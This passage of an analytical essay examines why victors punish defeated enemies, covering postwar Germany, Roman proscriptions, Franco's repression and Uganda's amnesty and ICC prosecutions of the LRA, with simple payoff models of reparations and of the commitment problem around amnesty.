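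Suppose an Allied country could take machinery worth $10 million from a German factory that would otherwise earn $4 million a year from exports. If the occupiers have to supply the food those earnings would have bought, they will have spent $12 million after three years, more than the machinery was worth. The Allies as a whole then lose by taking it, although the country that gets the machinery still gains.

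Germany's neighbours suffered as well, because France, Belgium and the Netherlands needed German coal and steel and had sold a lot to Germany before the war. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the American government also feared that a poor western Europe would turn to communism, and it wanted the Germans on its side. By 1947 the weak Germany that had seemed to offer security in 1944 seemed to give another rival an opportunity.

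New orders, known as JCS 1779, replaced JCS 1067 in July 1947. USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) printed a summary for the occupation's staff. According to this summary, Washington now held that a prosperous Europe required "the economic contributions of a stable and productive Germany". The United States would not pay for Germany's reparations to other countries by spending more in Germany. Once the removals for reparations were over, Germans were to be free to develop their industry and raise their standard of living.

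The next month the British and Americans raised the limit on steel in their zones to 10.7 million tons. From 1948 the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, provided western Germany with about $1.4 billion. Meanwhile, dismantling continued, and in some towns crews were still removing machinery in 1950.

This time the western powers gave up the forms of incapacitation that were depriving them of production, but kept the others. The orders of July 1947 allowed no let-up in disarmament, and American troops stayed. The western powers also dealt more gently with Germany's old debts. In 1953 they set repayments low enough not to strain the West German budget, which according to the University of Wuppertal reflected a lesson from the earlier argument over reparations.

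### The Soviet zone

The Soviet Union took as much as it could from its zone in the east. Its crews removed whole factories and pulled up the second track on many railway lines. Historians often put the total at or above the $10 billion Stalin had asked for at Yalta in 1945. Eastern Germany had far fewer people than the west and lost a much larger share of its industry.

Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet people and wrecked much of the western Soviet Union, so the Soviet government had reason to take German machinery both for revenge and to rebuild. It first dismantled factories and shipped them east, but much of the machinery rusted beside railway lines or never worked again. From 1946 Soviet companies took over about two hundred of the largest remaining plants, left them in place and sent their output to the Soviet Union. This took more from the Germans over time and destroyed less,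 which suggests that the Soviet government cared about how much it gained.

The Soviet government did not have to persuade voters to pay for German food, and it was willing to let living standards fall further than the Americans were. It ended reparations from East Germany after its tanks put down an uprising there in June 1953. By then it was also trying to make East Germany an ally, and years of reparations had left the country poor.

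### When conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied the profits of several modern occupations, including the Ruhr, Nazi-occupied Europe and the Soviet bloc. He found that ruthless conquerors could profit from industrial countries, although many scholars had assumed this was no longer possible because the people would resist and the economy would fall apart. A modern economy gives an occupier many ways to apply pressure, since people depend on wages, rations and electricity, and factory owners have a lot to lose. Liberman estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered country adds half as much to the conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally would.

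Conquest was unprofitable when the occupier lacked the will to use force, the country was too undeveloped, the occupation was too short, or strategic aims conflicted with profit. The last condition applied to the western Allies after 1947. They might have extracted more from Germany if they had been ruthless, but they wanted a partner against the Soviet Union.

*Vassals can be good for you*, a Times Higher Education review of Liberman's book, describes his answer as firm but heavily qualified. The most important qualification is what counts as a cost. Soviet profits from eastern Europe look much smaller if the costs include the arms race with the western alliance that formed partly in response to Soviet control there.

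Liberman's finding means that extraction can continue to harm people long after a war, and that a victor may need to keep repressing them to collect.

### Nuremberg

In November 1945 the four Allied powers put leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Churchill had favoured a quicker course, shooting the main leaders once they were identified, and Morgenthau's plan had included a similar proposal. The trial lasted almost a year. The court sentenced twelve defendants to death and seven to prison, and acquitted three.

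The Nuremberg defendants were already in prison, so trying them did little to incapacitate them. The advantage of a trial over summary execution was that the public could follow it. The prosecutors put thousands of German documents on record and showed film from the concentration camps, partly so that Germans could not later deny what had happened. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, presented the case as a way to use law against future wars of aggression, so he was addressing governments that might start such wars as well as the defendants.

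It is hard to tell whether the trial deterred anyone. Leaders who start wars usually expect to win them, so a threat to try the losers may not deter them much. The trial also satisfied a desire for retribution, and nobody can separate this from its value as a warning. The Allies could have made the guilty suffer without the documents and the acquittals, but a retributive victor may also want a public verdict, as the slider experiment suggested.

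The western powers were not willing to sacrifice much to keep punishing war criminals. The orders of July 1947 called for an early end to the war-crimes programme. In January 1951, with the Korean War under way and Washington hoping for West German soldiers, the American High Commissioner, John McCloy, reviewed the sentences from the later American trials. He upheld five of fifteen death sentences and shortened most of the prison terms.

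### A moral defence of punitive terms

The philosopher Benjamin Koons (2026) argues in *The Justice of Punitive Wars* that a group of allied states may justly go to war with one of its own members to punish it. On his view, the punishment is the terms imposed on the offender, and the fighting is only a way to make the offender accept them. He gives the Treaty of Versailles as an example.

Koons argues that such terms can give the offender what it deserves, deter other states (the audience effect), and reform the offender by changing its leaders or constitution, as in Japan after 1945. To illustrate deterrence, he imagines a country in which a neighbouring state has murdered every member of one ethnic group. The neighbour hated only that group, so it has no reason to attack again. But another state hates a different group from the same country, and will kill members of that group who are on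 holiday there if the first massacre goes unpunished. So the country has to punish the neighbour to deter the other state, even though the neighbour no longer threatens it.

One objection to punishing a state is that it hurts people who did nothing wrong. Koons replies that a group can be guilty even when none of its members is, and that a fine on the public treasury takes from citizens only what they have as citizens. He suggests that the Allies could have dissolved Germany in 1919 into states such as Bavaria and Hanover, which would have punished Germany without necessarily making any German worse off. Reparations on the scale of the 1920s could not have avoided hurting individuals, because taxes would have had to rise, including for people who were children in 1914.

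Koons also holds that if retribution is good in itself, it may be worth risking many lives for. A victor that agrees has a reason to punish even when there is no one left to deter. But the argument is about what justice permits, and it would persuade only a victor that cares about this kind of justice.

He thinks Versailles failed because the Allies did not enforce it, and Marks partly agrees. Neither explains how the Allies could have kept themselves willing to enforce it for decades, even when each new sanction no longer seemed worthwhile, which is the commitment problem again.

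### What each measure was for

| Measure | Main gain for the victors | Other likely gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reparations after 1919 | Extraction | Retribution, slowing Germany's recovery |
| C bonds | Satisfying voters at home | Almost nothing from Germany |
| Ruhr occupation | Coercion | Extraction |
| Limits on the German army after 1919 | Incapacitation | None obvious |
| Limits on industry, 1945–47 | Incapacitation | Extraction, some retribution |
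| Western dismantling | Incapacitation | Extraction for the devastated countries |
| Soviet removals | Extraction | Incapacitation, retribution |
| Nuremberg | Deterrence of others | Retribution, incapacitation |

This sorting relies heavily on the reasons officials gave, and a government that wanted revenge could easily have described it as a precaution against the next war. The victors' actions when a measure became expensive are better evidence. The western powers dropped the limits on industry once they had to pay for the results, but kept the disarmament. The Soviet government stopped moving factories when it could get more by running them in place. These changes fit the view that victors harm a beaten enemy for what they expect to gain, and that a desire for retribution alone does not sustain expensive punishment for long.

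Comparing Germany after 1918 and after 1945 gives limited evidence about the effects of punishment, because so much else was different. In 1918 Germany signed an armistice with its army still in the field and most of the country unoccupied, and a German government continued to control taxation. In 1945 the victors governed Germany themselves and could disarm it without German consent. The United States refused to guarantee France's security after the first war, but kept an army in Germany after the second. In 1947 fear of the Soviet Union gave western Europe a reason to want a strong Germany that had no equivalent in 1921. The world economy also collapsed in 1929 and boomed in the 1950s. Any of these differences might have made the second peace last, even if the victors had collected the same reparations both times.

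The American reversal between 1945 and 1947 avoids some of these problems, since the victor and the loser were the same throughout. But Americans had also had two years of peace in which to calm down, and what Schelling wrote about their cooling anger towards Japan may apply here too. Comparing the eastern and western zones is also difficult, because the Soviet Union had lost far more than the United States and was far poorer, so it had more to avenge and a greater need for the machinery.

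All these victors could also eventually take their troops home, whereas the winners of a civil war have to keep living among the people they defeated.

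## Civil-war victors: Sulla, Caesar and Franco

After a civil war the losers stay in the country. They may own land the winners want, and some know how to lead an army or have cousins in the new government. A victor with complete military power over them can still fear them. Sulla and Caesar in ancient Rome and Franco in twentieth-century Spain all had such power. Sulla hunted his enemies down, while Caesar pardoned most of his. Franco's courts had tens of thousands shot, and his government released most of the other prisoners within a few years.

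Several motives could lead a victor to go on killing, imprisoning or robbing people after he has won, and they predict different victims.

| Motive | Likely victims | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of renewed resistance | People able to lead or fight, rich or poor | Death, disarmament or a change of sides |
| Seizing property | The rich, whatever they did in the war | Running out of estates |
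| Rewarding supporters | Owners of land or jobs that supporters want | Having paid the supporters |
| Intimidation | Anyone whose fate many people will see | A population that no longer thinks of resisting |
| Revenge or ideology | People the victor blames, even if they are harmless or dead | Fading anger, or a rising cost |

A victor who fears his enemies will try to incapacitate them, and seizing their property is extraction. Rewarding supporters is also extraction, except that the victor passes on the proceeds in return for loyalty. These motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead him to target different people. A greedy victor should be more likely than a frightened one to target a rich man who stayed out of the war, and less likely to target a penniless union organiser.

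### Sulla's lists

Lucius Cornelius Sulla was a Roman general who marched his army on Rome in 88 BC, outlawed his rivals and left to fight a war in the East. While he was away, those rivals, led by Marius and Cinna, took the city back and declared him a public enemy. Both leaders had died by the time he returned in 83. On 1 November 82 he crushed their followers at the Colline Gate, on the edge of Rome, and soon became dictator.

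Within a week of the battle, Sulla had published the names of 520 enemies on whitened boards in the Forum, 80 of them on the first day. Under this proscription, anyone could legally kill a man on the list, and whoever brought in his head received 48,000 sesterces, about 100 years' pay for an ordinary soldier. A slave who killed a listed master gained his freedom, and the penalty for helping a listed man was death. The state auctioned the victims' estates and barred their descendants from public office.

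The first names on Sulla's list look like a security measure. He arranged them by rank, starting with the four surviving enemies who had held the consulship, Rome's highest office, and included almost every magistrate elected since 88 BC. But he welcomed men who had served under Cinna and then joined him when he landed in Italy. His much better treatment of these men than of their former colleagues suggests fear more than revenge, since they had already shown which side they would fight on.

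By publishing the names, Sulla also told everyone else that they were safe. According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, Sulla's men had been killing without a list until a young senator asked him to at least reassure those he meant to spare. But Sulla weakened this assurance by adding more names at his supporters' urging.

Some of the killings had little to do with security. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, who took no part in politics, found his own name on the boards and blamed his estate in the Alban hills. Sextus Roscius, a landowner from the town of Ameria, had even supported Sulla. After unknown men killed him in Rome, Chrysogonus, one of Sulla's freed slaves, added Roscius's name to a list that had already closed and bought his farms for 2,000 sesterces. Cicero, who defended Roscius's son in court, valued them at 6 million. He may have exaggerated to help his case, but other buyers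 of confiscated property also profited greatly.

Sulla's daughter bought a villa that had belonged to Marius for 300,000 sesterces and soon sold it for about 2 million, so she had paid 15% of its value. According to an ancient summary of Livy's history, the treasury received 350 million from all the sales. If every buyer got the same discount, the estates were worth 350 million ÷ 0.15, or about 2.3 billion sesterces, which was also the historian François Hinard's estimate. Israel Shatzman used a different method and estimated about 1.9 billion. One villa is weak evidence for the discount on every estate, but on either estimate the buyers gained more than four times as much as the treasury did.

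A victor who mainly wanted money would have held out for better prices, so the sales make more sense as rewards for followers. Crassus, later one of the richest men in Rome, profited hugely from them. A former centurion named Lucius Luscius collected 144,000 sesterces for three heads and had turned it into 10 million by 64 BC. People like these could lose their new property if the exiles came back, so they had a reason to defend Sulla's settlement after he was gone. Barring the victims' sons from office, a ban that lasted until 49 BC, also protected the buyers, because a son in high office might have tried to recover his father's land.

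Neither fear nor greed explains everything Sulla did. His soldiers slaughtered thousands of prisoners from the Samnites, a people of southern Italy. The prisoners had no estates worth seizing, but they were dangerous fighters, so fear could explain their killing. Sulla's men also displayed heads in the Forum, which could frighten onlookers, and left bodies unburied, which Romans believed would harm the dead in the afterlife. Sulla even had the remains of his rival Marius dug up and scattered. Marius could no longer resist him, so this looks like hatred.

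The lists also helped prolong the fighting. Historians know the names of 75 of the proscribed, and 18 of them escaped to join Quintus Sertorius, a general who fought Sulla's government in Spain for most of the 70s BC. Sulla's law gave them no way to recover their old positions at home, so they had little to gain by surrendering.

### Caesar's pardons

Julius Caesar invaded Italy in January 49 BC to fight most of the Senate and Pompey, a former commander under Sulla. Within weeks he captured about fifty senators and other leading men at Corfinium, along with their commander, Domitius Ahenobarbus, and let them all go. In a letter that survives among Cicero's papers, he called this a new way of winning. He wrote that cruelty had brought other victors hatred, that only Sulla had held on to his victory, and that he did not intend to imitate Sulla.

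These pardons helped Caesar while the war lasted. Cicero noticed that Italian towns were warming to Caesar, and a garrison that expects a pardon has less reason to hold out. But Domitius, once pardoned, went straight to Marseille to lead its defence and died fighting Caesar the following year.

Caesar kept pardoning opponents after he beat Pompey in 48 BC. Marcus Brutus and Gaius Cassius were both pardoned and held high office under him in 44 BC. He was less forgiving towards men who accepted a pardon and then fought him again. He also sold the property of Pompey and other dead enemies, so he could raise money from the war without killing his prisoners.

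On 15 March 44 BC, a group of senators stabbed Caesar to death. He had recently become dictator for life and dismissed his bodyguard. Ancient writers say that more than sixty men joined the plot, which Marcus Brutus and Cassius led. Two other conspirators, Decimus Brutus and Gaius Trebonius, had been Caesar's generals, and the philosopher Seneca later remarked that more friends than enemies had killed him. Executing all his old opponents would have removed Marcus Brutus and Cassius, but not the anger at his power or the conspirators from his own side.

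Pardoning enemies can be sensible even if it ends this badly, and Caesar's mistake may have been to dismiss his guards rather than to spare his enemies. Suppose each pardoned enemy is worth 2 units to the victor, through his services and through the example that persuades others to surrender, but has a 0.1% chance of bringing about the victor's murder, a loss of 1,000 units. With 300 pardons, the victor gains 600 units and runs about a 26% risk of murder, an expected loss of roughly 260. The pardons are still worthwhile, but a bodyguard that halved the risk would also be worth having if its drawbacks came to less than 130 units.

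### Avenging Caesar and paying for a war

In November 43 BC Mark Antony, Marcus Lepidus and Caesar's young heir Octavian took power together as triumvirs and revived the proscription. The historian Appian gives what he presents as a translation of their edict, in which they justify the killing as both revenge and a precaution. They say that Caesar spared his captives and was then killed by them, so the triumvirs mean to strike first.

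The triumvirs also needed money. Brutus and Cassius controlled the eastern provinces and were raising an army there, and the triumvirs had to pay their own troops before they could fight that army. Confiscated estates did not raise enough, so they revived an old property tax and tried to tax about 1,400 wealthy women, then cut the number to about 400 after the women protested. Hinard puts the number of proscribed men at about 300, while Appian counted 300 senators and some 2,000 members of the next rank. Appian's higher figure may include everyone who lost property or died up to 39 BC.

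The triumvirs also bargained over the names on the lists. Antony allowed his uncle to be listed, Lepidus allowed his brother, and Octavian let Antony add Cicero, who had attacked Antony in a series of speeches. Both relatives survived, but Antony's soldiers killed Cicero and displayed his head and hands in the Forum.

In 39 BC the triumvirs made peace with Pompey's son Sextus, who had sheltered many of the proscribed in Sicily and was cutting off Rome's grain. They agreed that most of these fugitives could come home and recover a quarter of their property, but they excluded Caesar's assassins. So the triumvirs gave up most of the punishment when doing so could restore the grain supply, but still insisted on avenging Caesar. Octavian had the last known assassin, Cassius of Parma, put to death about fourteen years after the murder. By then Cassius had also fought for Antony in a new war against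 Octavian, so even this killing may not have been purely revenge.

### Franco's courts after April 1939

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when army officers rebelled against the Republic's elected left-wing government. The rebels, who called themselves Nationalists, won a complete victory under General Francisco Franco on 1 April 1939. Their military courts then tried supporters of the Republic for "military rebellion", although it was the Nationalists who had rebelled. Franco's brother-in-law Ramón Serrano Suñer, who had helped to build the legal case for these trials, admitted in his memoirs that they were justice turned on its head.

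Ruiz (2005), in *A Spanish genocide?*, gives a figure of about 50,000 executions after the Spanish Civil War, in addition to about 100,000 by the Nationalists during it. Ramón Salas Larrazábal, a Francoist general, admitted to no more than 22,716 in 1977, and the American historian Stanley Payne counted at least 28,000 up to 1945. The 50,000 figure draws on local studies of cemetery and death registers, which by 1999 had covered just under half of Spain's provinces in detail. These studies also show that some early reports were far too high. In 1945 British diplomats reported 4,586 executions in one Basque province, where recent research suggests about 600.

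Spain had 20,000 prison places at the end of 1939 and about 270,000 people in prison. The following October, the head of the prison service told Franco that the jails still held 106,130 people convicted by military courts, including 8,340 under sentence of death. Another 33,896 had sentences awaiting confirmation, and 94,286 had not yet been tried. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, visited Spain that month. According to Ruiz, he was apparently shocked by the scale of the repression and advised Franco to win workers over instead.

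Fear of resistance explains much of the killing early in the war. After Nationalist troops shot captured militiamen at Badajoz in August 1936, their colonel asked an American journalist, "Was I supposed to turn them loose in my rear?" In 1937 Franco set up camps to sort captives by loyalty. Of the 106,822 prisoners classified by the end of that year, 55% were found reliable enough to fight for him and another 32% went into labour battalions. The army could now guard or recruit men it might earlier have shot, and executions fell. In Badajoz province, 79% of executions took place in 1936 and only 15.5% after March 1939. The killing was also on a smaller scale in the big cities that fell last. Ruiz gives 1,716 executions for Barcelona province and at least 3,113 for Madrid, compared with 8,000 for Seville, which the Nationalists took at the start.

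By the end of the war, the courts mainly imposed prison terms. In Albacete province, about 3% of military sentences led to an execution. In a sample of 947 convictions from Madrid, the most common sentences were between eight and twelve years.

The choice of whom to shoot after the war often looks like revenge for killings in the Republican zone, where Ruiz estimates that up to 50,000 people died. In July 1939 a court tried the whole Republican leadership of the village of Valdepiélagos, near Madrid. It sentenced a councillor and a trade union leader to death for the 1936 murder of the local fascist leader. The Communist mayor, who could presumably have led any new resistance, got a prison term for confiscating property. The government's sentencing guidelines of January 1940 made the death penalty automatic for 17 offences, 13 of which involved taking part in murders.

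But the courts did not punish only murderers. They usually tried defendants in groups, and each group met its lawyer only hours before the trial. In Córdoba, victims' relatives sometimes investigated the accused. A firing squad executed the mayor of Leganés for the murder of a monk, which militiamen from elsewhere had committed, although the court accepted that he had helped other monks. Former ministers and party leaders rarely escaped a death sentence, even without evidence of murder. Their deaths could have intimidated or incapacitated the opposition as well as punished it.

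A few punishments make sense only in terms of the regime's ideology. Julián Vidal Torres had spied for the Nationalists while working as a prosecutor in a Republican military court, and he negotiated the peaceful surrender of Guadalajara province. A Nationalist court still sentenced him to twelve years in prison, because anyone who had served on a Republican court had by definition helped the "rebels", as the regime called the Republicans. Jailing him removed no threat and could only discourage future spies.

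### Seizing property without killing its owners

Sulla's killers often picked the rich, whereas over two-thirds of the people Franco's regime shot after the war in Alicante, Albacete and Madrid were workers or peasants. A regime that killed people for their estates would have chosen richer victims. Ruiz also found that peasants condemned in Madrid were the least likely group to have their sentences commuted. This does not prove that the courts preferred to shoot the poor, because many Republicans were poor, and so were 53% of the defendants in a sample of 166 acquittals.

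Franco also took property through the Law of Political Responsibilities, issued in February 1939, which punished support for the Republic with fines, confiscation, banishment and bans on work. The law applied to conduct as far back as October 1934, covered "serious passivity" towards the Nationalists, and let the state collect from the heirs of the dead. Anyone convicted by a military court was automatically investigated under it. Heredia Urzaiz (2013) describes the law as an extension of wartime rules on seizing property, and notes that many families had to pay large sums to avoid losing everything. In Galicia, in north-western Spain, the army and the militias were the main beneficiaries of such seizures. Greed explains these fines much better than it explains the executions, since the regime did not have to kill people to take their property.

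The regime also rewarded its supporters with jobs. In August 1939 it reserved 80% of posts in the administration for Nationalist veterans, people who had suffered for the cause, and their relatives. The quota gave the regime a reason to dismiss public employees, but it did not need to shoot them to do that either.

### What the numbers can say about motives

*The double logic of internal purges*, by Balcells and Villamil (2020), uses the dismissals of schoolteachers under Franco to compare fear with ideology. Franco's government suspended every public schoolteacher and made them reapply for their jobs. A commission in each province then asked the mayor, the priest and the police about each teacher. The study covers 8,750 teachers in eight provinces.

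During the war, teachers in left-wing towns were much more likely to be dismissed. The published estimates imply that, other things being equal, a teacher in a town where the left won 70% of the 1936 vote faced about 2.4 times the odds of dismissal of one in a town where it won 30%. After the war, a town's vote no longer predicted dismissal, and the odds of dismissal fell to about a tenth of their wartime level. Teachers with Basque surnames now had about five times the odds of being forced to move out of their region, and those with Catalan surnames about one and a half times. Neither group was more likely to lose the right to teach.

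Balcells and Villamil conclude that the regime first tried to remove possible enemies behind its lines and later used the purge to make the schools more Spanish. They also mention other possible explanations for the shift. By 1939 the Nationalists had already killed, jailed or driven out most left-wing activists, and they had better information on individuals, so they may no longer have needed a town's vote as a guide. The shift therefore doesn't show that fear or hatred of the left had faded. It is evidence against the idea that the purge was mainly a way to free up jobs for veterans, since dismissals should then have risen when the soldiers came home.

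In *Rivalry and Revenge*, a study of all 1,062 municipalities of Catalonia, Balcells found more violence against civilians where the left and right had been evenly matched before the war. Places with more violence early on also had more later, which is consistent with revenge. In a book with the same title, Balcells argues that both sides killed where doing so could shift the local balance of power after the war. *Why do the victors kill the vanquished?*, which compares two Italian provinces at the end of the Second World War, likewise concludes that killings after a victory can serve to shape a country's political future.

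A close vote is a better sign of political rivalry than of wealth. But rivalry gives people past grievances to avenge as well as future elections to worry about, so these findings cannot fully separate revenge from calculation. A stronger test of greed would compare defendants who faced similar charges to see whether the courts had landowners shot more often.

If the killing was meant to destroy support for the left permanently, it failed in some places. Villamil (2021) compared 2,100 Spanish municipalities and found that those where the Nationalists had killed more people during the war voted further to the left when democracy returned four decades later. This was mainly true where underground left-wing networks had survived. Fear may still have kept people quiet in the meantime.

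### Why Franco released his prisoners

Franco rejected an amnesty but let prisoners work off part of their sentences. He began planning this system in March 1938 with help from the Catholic Church, according to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Redemption of sentences through labour*. The system excluded prisoners who would not repent. Gómez Bravo (2011) stresses the system's religious side in *Claves del modelo penintenciario franquista (1936-1948)*. Its supporters believed that suffering and work could atone for sin. Franco himself divided prisoners into hardened criminals and those capable of sincere repentance, a distinction his regime would not have needed if it had wanted only to annihilate its enemies.

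Forced labour also made money for both the state and private firms, according to Mendiola's *Forced Labour in Franco's Spain*, although prisoners' productivity was a problem. But from 1941 the government released prisoners in large numbers, which suggests that labour was not its main reason for holding them.

| Year | Civil-war sentences newly eligible for parole | Prisoners released on parole |
|---|---|---|
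| 1941 | Up to 12 years | 47,234 |
| 1942 | No new threshold | 29,353 |
| 1943 | Up to 20 years in March, up to 30 in December | 57,549 |
| 1944 | No new threshold | 24,721 |
| 1945 | General pardon in October | 9,860 |

The releases of December 1943 and the pardon of 1945 excluded people convicted of taking part in murders. By February 1952 only 829 people were still in prison for offences from the civil war.

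Prison crowding clearly pushed the government towards these releases. As early as November 1939, a decree referred to the need to deal quickly with the "problem", and in May 1940 the head of the prison service complained to Franco that army lawyers did not grasp how serious it was. Even the former colonel from Badajoz, by then a minister, told Franco that the commissions reviewing sentences were too harsh. According to Presó de les Corts' *Issue of Probation Orders*, the regime considered its "prison problem" solved by the pardon of 1945.

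The evidence that money drove the releases is weaker. *Otro eufemismo de la verborrea represiva Franquista* (Torres Fabra, 2018) lists the economic burden among the prisons' problems, along with overloaded courts, poor hygiene and decaying buildings, but treats it as obvious and does not measure it. Ruiz explains the releases by crowding and the backlog of cases, not by prison budgets.

From 1941 the government commuted more than half of the death sentences in Madrid. Crowding alone can't explain this, because the government could also have emptied the prisons by shooting more people. A firing squad costs far less than ten years of food and guards. The regime must have seen less value in further executions than it had in 1939, or more value in keeping the prisoners alive.

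Some historians credit pressure from the Allies in the Second World War. Ruiz objects that the mass executions had largely ended by 1941, when Germany still seemed to be winning. His objection is strong for the executions and the first releases, but weaker for 1943, when the government extended parole to prisoners with the longest sentences just as the war was turning against Germany.

Punishment continued after release from prison. Torres Fabra writes that former prisoners needed a sponsor the regime trusted, usually reported to the authorities every two weeks and had to ask permission to move. Under the rules of 1941, the prison priest also had to examine prisoners on their religious knowledge. If the authorities thought a prisoner's return would cause alarm, they could banish him to a place more than 250 kilometres from home. This system gave the regime much of the security of imprisonment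 at a far lower cost, and former prisoners could earn their own living.

### Whether these wars were over

The Roman killings are weak evidence against the argument for stopping, because military victory had not settled the conflict. When Sulla published his lists, his enemies still held Sicily, Africa and Spain. The triumvirs had yet to fight Brutus and Cassius. Caesar had won every campaign by 44 BC, but some of the men he had pardoned killed him that year. Rome also shows that a victor can profit from killing people who pose no threat. Quintus Aurelius, for example, could probably do nothing that mattered to Sulla, but he owned an estate that could be confiscated.

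Spain is a harder case for the argument. After April 1939 the Republicans had no army and held no territory. Guerrillas fought on in the mountains, but most of Franco's prisoners had little chance of restarting the war. His courts still had about 50,000 people shot. Some of these deaths probably intimidated the population and some removed capable opponents, but the courts' interest in past murders suggests that revenge was a large part of the motive. This contradicts the argument's second premise, that a punisher gains only by changing the enemy's behaviour. Franco could still have been rational, because he and his supporters seem to have wanted revenge.

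The later years fit the argument better. While the government was releasing people it had punished for the war, it kept punishing its current opponents. It passed a new law against the guerrillas in 1947, and in 1974 and 1975 at least 305 civilians still came before military courts for offences such as insulting the armed forces. The regime could still influence what these people, and anyone tempted to imitate them, chose to do.

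Franco's government released nearly all of its civil-war prisoners long before 1969, when a decree ended prosecutions for civil-war offences. Cooling anger may explain American restraint towards Japan, but it is a less likely explanation for these releases, because Franco's government showed few signs of forgiving anyone. In 1965 Franco was still telling his cousin that the army had risen to save Spain from chaos, and the 1969 decree still called the conflict a war of liberation.

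## Amnesty and prosecution in Uganda's war with the Lord's Resistance Army

Sulla's law gave the men on his lists nothing to gain by surrendering, and some of them fought on in Spain for years. A rebel leader today who expects to go to prison when a war ends has the same reason to keep fighting. Uganda's government learned this in its war with the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), when it offered every rebel a pardon and then asked an international court to prosecute the leaders.

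Joseph Kony, a former altar boy from the Acholi people of northern Uganda, began his rebellion against President Yoweri Museveni in 1987. His Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) massacred civilians and abducted children to fill its ranks. The United Nations estimates that the war killed more than 100,000 people and that the LRA abducted 60,000 children, according to TRT World's *ICC confirms 39 war crimes charges against Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony*. Nearly two million people ended up in camps. The Citizen's *Joseph Kony* reports that from 1994 Sudan gave the LRA weapons and a refuge, so Kony could retreat across the border when the Ugandan army pressed him.

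### Pardons for the fighters

Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 offered a pardon to any rebel who gave up fighting and pledged allegiance to the constitution. Parliament first passed it for six months but has kept extending it. The Independent's *Uganda pardons 28,340 ex-rebels in 25-year peace push* reports the Amnesty Commission's count that 28,340 people have used it, including 13,605 from the LRA. Most of the others came from three smaller rebel groups. The Commission also gave 24,003 former fighters household goods and farm tools, and helped 25,337 resettle into civilian life, for example by training them as carpenters or tailors.

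The government had little reason to punish most of these people. Many had joined the LRA only because it had kidnapped them, and a pardoned teenager was unlikely to start another war. But fighters still in the bush had to believe the offer, and Kony's commanders told them the army would kill anyone who went home. In Gulu, the main northern town, a radio station countered this by having former fighters tell their old comrades on air that they were alive and free. Each pardon the government honoured also made the offer more credible to those still fighting.

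We cannot tell from the number of pardons how many fighters would have left anyway. In 2012 the government let the part of the Act that granted pardons lapse. This raised fears that fewer LRA fighters would defect, and the government restored the pardon the following year. The amnesty may have put some civilians in danger, because a commander who is losing fighters may use terror to keep the rest. The political scientist Broache links some of the LRA's violence to its leaders' attempts to prevent or punish defections.

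### Warrants for the leaders

In December 2003 Uganda referred the war to the International Criminal Court (ICC), a new permanent court in The Hague that tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Uganda's amnesty did not bind the court. In July 2005 the court issued its first arrest warrants, for Kony and four of his commanders, and it made them public that October.

Peace talks began the next summer in Juba, in what is now South Sudan. On 26 August 2006 the two sides signed their first formal truce of the war, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Museveni had publicly offered Kony an amnesty if he made peace, but the court insisted that Uganda still had to arrest him.

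Over the next eighteen months the negotiators agreed that a special division of Uganda's High Court would try the worst crimes, alongside Acholi reconciliation ceremonies. They hoped that trials at home would persuade the ICC to drop its case. The LRA wanted the ICC to lift its warrants before Kony signed, but the government would ask for this only afterwards. In April 2008 Kony did not turn up to sign the final agreement. That December the Ugandan army attacked his camps in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and over the following weeks the LRA killed hundreds of Congolese villagers.

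### What a doubtful promise is worth

Suppose that fighting on is worth 4 to a rebel leader. A settlement with an amnesty is worth 6, because he can live at home without soldiers hunting him. A settlement followed by prison is worth −10. If q is the chance that somebody breaks the promise of amnesty after he has disarmed, settling is worth

6(1 − q) − 10q = 6 − 16q

He settles only if this is more than 4, so q must be below 12.5%. He prefers peace with an amnesty to war, but a 13% risk of prison is enough to keep him fighting.

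A rebel's risk of punishment grows when several people or institutions could break the promise of amnesty. If there is a 7% chance that the government will arrest him and an independent 7% chance that an international court will, his total risk is 1 − 0.93 × 0.93, or about 13.5%. He would accept either risk alone, but the combined risk keeps him fighting. Museveni could promise only what his own government would do, and by referring the war to the ICC he had brought in a prosecutor he could not dismiss.

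A government can also make settlement more attractive through military pressure, which lowers the value of fighting on. If that value falls from 4 to 0, the leader will accept a risk of up to 37.5%. The government can also improve life after surrender. If fighting on is still worth 4 but amnesty is worth 8 instead of 6, he will accept a risk of up to about 22%. The tools and training that Uganda gave former fighters probably helped in this way, but it is hard to imagine a payment that would make up for life in prison.

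Suppose another year of war would leave the government 20 units worse off, and punishing the leader after he surrenders would make it 3 units better off, perhaps because voters want revenge. Once he has disarmed, the government does better to punish him. The leader can foresee this, so he expects prison and keeps fighting, and the government loses 20 units. If it could bind itself not to punish him before he surrenders, he would settle and the government would be 20 units better off than if the war continued.

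This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, because nobody believes the victor's promise not to punish a leader who surrenders. The more the victor would gain from punishing the leader, whether through revenge or by deterring others, the less credible the promise is. Deterrence is a large part of the ICC's purpose, since its founders wanted future warlords to see that a peace deal would not protect them from prosecution.

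Exile used to be one way around the problem, because a leader who had left the country was out of his enemies' reach. Uganda's dictator Idi Amin, whose government killed several hundred thousand people, fled in 1979 as rebels and Tanzanian troops marched on the capital, and he lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died. Krcmaric (2018) argues in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* that international prosecution has removed this option for leaders responsible for atrocities.

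Charles Taylor's case gave such leaders good reason to worry. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, and Nigeria's president announced that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. The United States and other governments then pressed Nigeria to give him up, and George W. Bush refused to meet Nigeria's president until it did. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, the year the Juba talks began, and he later received a fifty-year prison sentence.

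A promise written into law is somewhat harder to break than one made in a speech, but a later parliament can repeal the law. The UN Security Council can suspend an ICC case, but only for twelve months at a time, and a leader deciding whether to disarm for good needs a promise that lasts longer. He could keep some of his fighters in case the promise is broken, but then the government has to fear that he will restart the war.

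### The trials of Ongwen and Kwoyelo

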